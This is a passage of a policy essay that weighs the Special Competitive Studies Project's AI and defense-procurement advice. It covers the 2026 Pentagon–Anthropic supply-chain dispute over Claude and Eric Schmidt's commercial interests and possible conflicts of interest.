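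SCSP is much firmer on security. In the AGI memo, it calls on government to mandate strong cybersecurity for AGI development and write clear rules for protecting model weights, the trained numbers that make a model work. SCSP generally prefers light regulation, but this exception is reasonable because a stolen model could help China immediately. Former officials told the House Intelligence Committee in July 2026 that American agencies had not kept pace with China's efforts to steal technology, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress*. RAND warns that overly strict requirements could slow innovation and burden small firms. Protecting the weights also wouldn't stop the copying that Elbaum describes, which requires only access to the public product.

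For more capable systems, SCSP wants several government "moonshot" programs modeled on the Manhattan Project. A steering committee of technologists and scientists would start the work during a six-month term. This fits poorly with SCSP's later advice to militaries not to build most of their capabilities themselves. In a memo item on "the nationalization issue", SCSP asks government to clarify its role and that of companies, but doesn't say what those roles should be. A lab would want to know that before deciding whether to cooperate.

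These are SCSP's positions, and Schmidt's own can differ. In March 2025, two months after the AGI memo, he wrote *Superintelligence Strategy* with Dan Hendrycks and Alexandr Wang. They argued against a Manhattan Project for AGI, partly because rivals might respond with hostile countermeasures.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

SCSP's advice to license models assumes that supplier and customer will agree on their use. In 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic did not.

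Claude was the first frontier model on the government's classified networks. It was made available there through Palantir, a data-analysis company, and Amazon Web Services (Vincent, 2026, *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision*). Fortune (2026) reported that in February 2026 it was still the only large language model authorized for the Pentagon's classified networks. Central Command, which directs American forces in the Middle East, used Claude through Palantir's Maven system. Steckler reports that the number of daily targets rose fivefold after Claude was added. This suggests that losing Claude would have been a significant loss for the Pentagon, but it doesn't show how many of the targets in Iran Claude helped to choose.

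Anthropic's contract terms prohibited use for lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In January Secretary Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into AI contracts. The Pentagon was pressing four labs to accept such terms, according to Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026). Relations between Anthropic and the Pentagon worsened after reports that American forces had used Claude in the January raid on Caracas that captured Nicolás Maduro. Anthropic raised concerns with Palantir about that use, as the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights recounts in *The Cost of Conscience* (2026).

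Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) recounts what happened next, based on the appeals court's opinion. On February 24 Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept the new terms, and the company refused on February 26. On March 3 he formally determined that Claude was a significant supply-chain risk, and three days later the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered its removal within 180 days. Semafor's *Pentagon’s Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks* reported that officials had also threatened to force the company to comply by using the Defense Production Act, which lets the president direct private industry.

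Pentagon officials argued that the government should only have to follow American law. The argument has some merit, because voters can remove a president but not a software company's chief executive, and a commander needs to know that a tool will work in a crisis. But a supplier can also have good reasons to refuse a job its product may do badly, and a customer who dislikes the terms can buy elsewhere. The University of Oxford (2026) published an expert comment noting that the Pentagon could have ended the contract or put it out to bid again. The designation went further by also barring contractors from using Claude in their Pentagon work.

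Two courts then reached different results. In August a federal judge in San Francisco ruled for Anthropic and found the government's actions retaliatory. On September 25 a panel of the D.C. Circuit appeals court ruled 2-1 for the Pentagon. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explains in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) that the cases concerned parallel designations under different laws. The appeals judges accepted the argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. By that reasoning, almost any supplier that updates its own model could be a risk, but SCSP wants the Pentagon to buy software because suppliers keep updating it.

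Anthropic asked the full court on October 13 to rehear the case. A week later, 17 former officials filed a supporting brief, arguing that the Pentagon's security rationale was a pretext. They pointed out that the Pentagon had announced the penalty on social media before producing a formal justification, and warned that the ruling would "threaten all defense contractors". The request was still pending on November 20, and Morse (2026) thought the full court would probably take the case (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

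SCSP and its advisers have made no known comment on the dispute. Vincent names three of the brief's 17 signatories: Avril Haines, Susan Rice and Jake Sullivan. None of them is among SCSP's leaders or the senior advisers to its 2024 intelligence report, but the other 14 may include an SCSP adviser.

The government struggled to remove Claude after banning it. In mid-July the Air Force told large contractors to strip Anthropic's products from weapons and control software by September 1, but within a month the contractors heard that they could ignore the order for now. According to *U.S. military wants AI dominance. Feuds and China may thwart it* (2026), senior NSA officials had argued that finding and patching weaknesses in the Pentagon's own systems would be far more difficult without Anthropic's Mythos model. The NSA kept its access, so the government was relying on a supplier it had declared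 a danger to national security.

### Three ways to depend less on one lab

The Pentagon has already begun to use several suppliers. On August 31, officials announced that ChatGPT and Grok had joined Google's Gemini on GenAI.mil, the department's AI portal, as Vincent (2026) reported in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*. If one company leaves, staff can switch to another. But someone must test, approve and connect every model, and prompts and procedures that work well with one may fail with another. Having several suppliers also helps less when one product is clearly the best, as the NSA thought Mythos was for its purposes. SCSP advises the agencies to buy together, but a single large purchase, though cheaper, could tie them all to the same company.

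An open-weight model gives an agency more independence, because the agency can run it on its own computers and the developer can't withdraw or change it. But the agency has to supply the hardware and engineers, and the model is somewhat out of date. Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that on December 3 the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best public closed models. An American intelligence agency is unlikely to trust a Chinese model with secrets, so the more relevant lag is the roughly six months for the best American one, Amazon's Ergo. That lag matters little for summarizing reports, but it could matter a lot in hacking and cyber defense, where a newer model may find weaknesses that an older one misses. SCSP's AGI memo calls for a "simple position" on the harms of open models, but it doesn't supply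 one or discuss open models as insurance against a developer withdrawing or changing a closed one.

Government could also build its own models, which would give it the most control but probably cost the most. SCSP's AGI memo says that several moonshots are affordable but gives no price. Congress has set aside $150 million through 2026 for the national laboratories to create AI models with industry, according to CSIS's *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs’ AI Partnerships*. Hiring would also be a problem. SCSP noted in 2022 that senior government pay was capped at $226,300, while some AI researchers earned more than $1 million. The government might end up compelling the existing labs to do the work. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) names the Defense Production Act as one possible way to do this. The government would then depend on the labs' engineers, some of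 whom would be unwilling.

For ordinary office work, several suppliers are probably enough. For jobs that can't stop in a war, an agency should also keep an American open-weight model installed and tested, since a model six months out of date is far better than none. Building models in-house makes the most sense for small ones that handle the most sensitive sources, and Usher and colleagues already allow this exception.

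## Schmidt's commercial interests and what they show

SCSP urges the government to buy more commercial AI and more drones. Schmidt founded, chairs and funds SCSP, and he also invests in AI and drone companies. The objection is that he could profit if the government follows SCSP's advice. Most of the published criticism, though, concerns official bodies he led before SCSP, and those bodies are subject to different ethics rules than a private think tank.

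### Who pays for SCSP

SCSP began as part of the Eric and Wendy Schmidt Fund for Strategic Innovation, a private foundation in California. The foundation's public tax return for 2021, *Return of Private Foundation* (2022), reports spending of $2,046,073 on SCSP, although SCSP launched only that October. The foundation treated SCSP as one of its own activities rather than as an outside grant recipient, and listed Bajraktari among its officers. Schmidt was the foundation's unpaid president and worked an average of one hour a week.

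SCSP has grown since then, with expenses of $13.4 million in a later filing, according to the grants database Granted AI. The foundation had $1.59 billion in assets at the end of 2024, with Schmidt still its president, according to ProPublica's *The Eric And Wendy Schmidt Fund For Strategic Innovation*. A May 2026 directory entry, Deep Tech Week's *Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP)*, lists SCSP under a sister foundation, the Eric & Wendy Schmidt Operating Foundation, with money still coming through the original fund. The change of parent does not affect the objection.

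The 2021 return also shows $2.35 million in payments to Hillspire for legal, technical and investment services. *Eric Schmidt's Hidden Influence Over US Defense Spending* (2022), by the watchdog group Tech Transparency Project, identifies Hillspire as Schmidt's family office, the firm that manages his wealth. The foundation stated that all its dealings with insiders fell within the legal exceptions. It received $359 million in contributions that year, presumably most of it from the Schmidts, so these payments are poor evidence that the foundation enriches him.

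The foundation also reported no attempt to influence legislation, although it is the parent of a group that sends recommendations to Congress. The tax rules make an exception for nonpartisan research.

Anyone can use these returns to see who pays for SCSP. But the returns don't cover what Schmidt owns personally or through his venture funds, and the objection is about those holdings.

### Complaints about Schmidt's earlier posts

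In October 2022 CNBC reported that Schmidt had invested in AI startups while he chaired NSCAI, without publicly disclosing the investments. CNBC wrote that there was no indication that he had broken any rules. Walter Shaub, a former director of the Office of Government Ethics, told CNBC that the investments were a conflict of interest, though a legal one.

Senator Elizabeth Warren raised the matter that December in a letter to then-Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin. NSCAI had called for doubling federal spending on AI research to $32 billion a year by 2026. Warren (2022) argued that the increase could send money to Schmidt and his business partners, who had put more than $2 billion into AI companies. She asked ten questions, including whether Schmidt had received an ethics waiver and whether the Pentagon had asked any board member to sell investments. She requested answers by January 17, 2023,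 but it is unclear whether Austin gave any.

Two advocacy groups had raised similar concerns earlier in 2022. One was the Tech Transparency Project. The other was the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), whose counsel Winters (2022) wrote *Playing Both Sides*. The main complaints concern different roles:

| Period | Schmidt's role | Complaint | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016–2020 | Chair of the Defense Innovation Board, which advised the defense secretary | Google won a $17 million image-recognition subcontract a year after the post gave him a view of how the Pentagon used such services | Warren |
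| 2018–2021 | Chair of NSCAI | He invested in Beacon, a logistics company that uses AI. His venture firm backed Rebellion Defense and Duality Technologies, which won military contracts | Warren |
| 2018–2021 | Chair of NSCAI | The government withheld all 38 pages of his financial disclosure | Winters |
| 2022 | Backer of America's Frontier Fund | The fund could steer public money to companies he had already invested in | Tech Transparency Project |
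| Since 2021 | Chair of SCSP | SCSP is a "privatized" NSCAI, and one of its blog posts put protective AI regulation down to "virtue signaling" | Winters |

Only the last complaint is about SCSP, and it is more a criticism of SCSP's opinions than evidence of a financial conflict. Warren's letter doesn't mention SCSP.

The complaints about NSCAI are stronger, but they show less than they may seem to. Schmidt had told the government about Beacon, and the 38-page disclosure gave the officials responsible for policing conflicts of interest a long list of his holdings, though the public did not have this information. Warren wrote that his investments and the lack of public disclosure "create the appearance" of profiteering, which is a weaker charge than corruption. She gave no example of Schmidt asking an official to pick a particular company.

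The largest figure in her letter, $950 million, is the ceiling on contracts for which the Air Force selected Rebellion Defense. Actual spending can be a tiny part of such a ceiling. In September 2026, for example, the Pentagon announced ten counter-drone contracts with a combined ceiling of $4.15 billion but had committed only $50 million, as Lawrence (2026) reported in *Pentagon task force, Army announce billions in counter-drone tech awards*.

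America's Frontier Fund is closer to SCSP because the two share people as well as money. The fund planned to invest a mix of public, private and philanthropic capital in microelectronics, AI and advanced networks. NSCAI had recommended a similar investment body in its final report. According to the Tech Transparency Project, a draft press release named Schmidt among the fund's directors and "anchor funders," but the fund took the draft down and a later list of directors did not include him. The 2021 tax return nonetheless shows that his foundation gave $3 million for the "America's Frontier Fund project". The concern about public money was still hypothetical in May 2022, when the fund had not formally launched and nobody outside it knew how much the government would contribute.

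Michèle Flournoy, one of SCSP's four original advisers, was also on the fund's board. She co-founded WestExec Advisors, a consulting firm that had worked for Schmidt Futures, his philanthropic venture. WestExec was also a partner in Ridgeline, a venture fund that invests in security companies. These roles date from 2022 and may have changed, but a disclosure of Schmidt's holdings alone would be incomplete because at least one of SCSP's advisers had a stake in the same market.

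### What the Federal Advisory Committee Act covers

The Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 generally requires outside groups that advise the federal government to hold open meetings and release their records. Its rules also require agencies to review members' interests for conflicts. Warren explains that the Pentagon treats committee members as special government employees. They must sign a statement disqualifying themselves from matters that could affect their disclosed holdings. A member who knowingly takes part anyway may be committing a crime punishable by up to five years in prison.

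NSCAI at first refused to follow the law's transparency rules. EPIC sued, and a court ordered the commission to open its meetings and records.

The act almost certainly doesn't cover SCSP. It applies to groups that Congress, the president or an agency sets up, and to groups that the president or an agency "utilizes" for advice. The Supreme Court read "utilizes" narrowly in *Public Citizen v. Department of Justice* (1989), holding that the act didn't cover an American Bar Association committee that the Justice Department routinely consulted about possible judges. SCSP is further from government than that committee was, since Schmidt set it up privately and it publishes its advice for anyone to use. The act might apply if an agency created a formal panel and had SCSP run it.

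SCSP therefore has no duty under the act to open its meetings or have an ethics official review Schmidt's investments. But its chief of staff, Angela Arriola Ponmakha, made sure that NSCAI complied with the act, according to her SCSP biography.

Warren's proposed remedy has the same gap. Her Anti-Corruption and Public Integrity Act would require agencies to publish ethics and recusal information for committee members, according to her Senate office's *Senator Warren Questions DoD on Former Google CEO’s Conflicts of Interest* (2022). That would have helped with NSCAI, but it would reveal nothing about SCSP.

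Lighter rules for a think tank are reasonable, because it has no official standing and officials can ignore it. But SCSP, a private body, took on NSCAI's chair, vice chair, executive director and much of its agenda, and the government's checks on conflicts of interest no longer applied.

### Where SCSP's advice and Schmidt's holdings overlap

SCSP's proposed 20 percent rule is the recommendation most likely to overlap with Schmidt's commercial interests, because it would direct a lot of procurement money to sensing, AI and autonomy, and his companies make such products.

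The clearest overlap is in drones. Perennial Autonomy, which Schmidt backs, came first in the deep-strike half of a Pentagon contest for cheap attack drones (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest 'Gauntlet' for Drone Dominance Program*; The Information, *Drone Startups Backed By Eric Schmidt and the Trump Family*). The Pentagon plans to buy about 60,000 drones from the winners of both halves. The 20 percent rule is meant to favor products like Perennial's, so Schmidt has a direct interest in the Pentagon adopting the rule.

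There is no sign that Schmidt needed influence to win. Military operators flew 1,858 sorties with 23 drones from 19 companies, and Perennial finished ahead of ten other entrants in its half. A month earlier, most of the startups competing for the $300 million in contracts had failed to build a drone without Chinese parts. But a fair contest doesn't remove the overlap, because the companies with the best drones gain most if the Pentagon spends more on drones.

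Perennial was not among the ten companies Lawrence listed in the September counter-drone awards. The task force behind the awards had also signed earlier contracts without naming all the suppliers, so Perennial's absence from the list does not rule out an earlier contract.

Schmidt also became chief executive of Relativity Space, a rocket company, in March 2025. The Pentagon buys rocket launches, but launch isn't one of the main technologies in the 20 percent rule, so the overlap here is slight.

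His AI interests are much broader. His venture funds, and others in which he has a stake, had invested in at least 57 AI companies, according to PYMNTS's *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt Emerges as Leader on AI Policy*. Winters lists among his interests Abacus.AI and SandboxAQ, an AI and quantum technology company spun out of Google's parent. Anthropic named Schmidt among the investors in its first funding round in May 2021, when he still chaired NSCAI.

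The 20 percent rule might do less for these companies than for a drone maker, because the military often pays for software subscriptions from its operating budget. They would gain more from SCSP's other advice, such as faster security approvals and licensing commercial language models for the intelligence agencies. Schmidt has stakes in so many AI companies that he would gain a little from almost any policy that increases government use of AI, even if SCSP favored no particular company.

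SCSP doesn't obviously promote the products of Schmidt's companies by name. The 2023 report *Offset-X* uses Tesla's cars and SpaceX's Starlink as its models of software-driven equipment, and Elon Musk runs both companies. This is only mild evidence against favoritism, since a rule about budget categories can help a company without naming it.

Several of SCSP's recommendations would not benefit an investor, or would cost him money. It has asked for more military programmers, a government computing cluster and mandatory cybersecurity for AGI developers. A think tank that existed only to enrich its chairman would probably have left these out. However, SCSP became more favorable to buying commercial AI between 2022 and 2025, which suits Schmidt's interests. Either the release of ChatGPT or his financial interest is enough to explain the change, and the reports alone can't show which mattered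 more.

### The replies

SCSP has been open about its parent foundation, which it named in its first press release. In the same release, Schmidt said he started the project because federal grants had helped launch his career and he wanted to give something back, and because his years on the two official bodies had convinced him that the country needed to organize itself differently. These reasons are plausible. People often invest in a technology because they think it matters, so his investments may follow from his beliefs rather than the other way around.

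The sums also make simple greed an unlikely motive. The Tech Transparency Project estimated Schmidt's fortune at $19 billion in 2022. The $300 million drone competition is less than 2 percent of that, and several companies will share it. SCSP costs him millions of dollars a year. But a permanent quota would be worth far more than one contest, and Schmidt could still care whether his drone company succeeds even though he is already rich.

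One of Schmidt's investments may even have given him a financial reason not to warn about Chinese AI. In 2019, while he chaired NSCAI and was giving such warnings, his private foundation made a $17 million investment that Tech Transparency Project's *Eric Schmidt Cozies Up to China's AI Industry* counts among his ties to that industry. The group presents this as hypocrisy, but a worsening rivalry with China could have hurt such an investment, so it fits badly with the theory that his warnings simply served his financial interests.

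Another reply is that government needs advice from people who have built the technology, and most of them have a financial stake in it. NSCAI's members also included executives from Google, Oracle and Amazon. A panel without any financial interests might have consisted mostly of people who had never shipped a product. This is a good reason for officials to ask Schmidt what goes wrong when a startup tries to sell to the Pentagon, but a weaker reason for him to chair the group that recommends how much the Pentagon should spend on startups' products.

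The best reply is that people outside SCSP have reached some of the same conclusions. In a Carnegie study, Steckler blames bureaucracy for much of Replicator's failure, and CFR also wants the Pentagon to use AI at scale. Carnegie, CFR and RAND are not among the recipients of grants that Schmidt's foundation paid in 2021, though they may have taken his money in other years or from other sources. RAND offers weak independent support anyway, because it ran the Taiwan games with SCSP. The 2011 Army history that Steckler cites is better evidence, because the Army wrote it a decade before SCSP existed.

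Outsiders agree that the Pentagon buys too slowly, but there is much less agreement on how to fix this. The case for a fixed 20 percent comes from SCSP.

### What disclosure or recusal would settle

Schmidt's investments matter more where readers have to take SCSP's word for a claim than where they can check it. One example is the advice to avoid building most capabilities in-house, which he and Bajraktari based on visits and conversations that nobody else can review. Another is the figure of 20 percent, which could as easily have been 10 or 30. His investments don't change the fact that the Pentagon took years to approve requirements, and anyone can check Replicator's deliveries against its target.

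Schmidt's commercial interests may also affect which questions SCSP asks. For instance, its Taiwan games sought solutions from technologists, and the published results do not compare these with concrete shelters, in which Schmidt has no known investment. There is no evidence that he chose the question or changed an answer. But staff may avoid subjects that their foundation's president would not welcome, even if nobody tells them to.

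The easiest improvement would be for every SCSP report to list the relevant holdings of Schmidt, his venture funds and the senior advisers. The list should state what each company makes, roughly how large the stake is and whether the company sells to the government. Schmidt's biography for a House hearing in March 2023, *Eric Schmidt, SCSP Chair*, describes him as a technologist, entrepreneur and philanthropist but mentions none of his investments, so a lawmaker reading it would have had no reason to ask about them.

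A list would show where the overlaps are, and it might clear SCSP of suspicion on subjects with no overlap. It couldn't show why SCSP made a recommendation, so Schmidt should also stay out of reports that propose spending on drones, including the choice of topic and the opening letter. Even then, the staff would depend on his money. Selling his drone stakes would remove that conflict, and an outside review of the spending proposals by people he neither pays nor appoints would reduce it.
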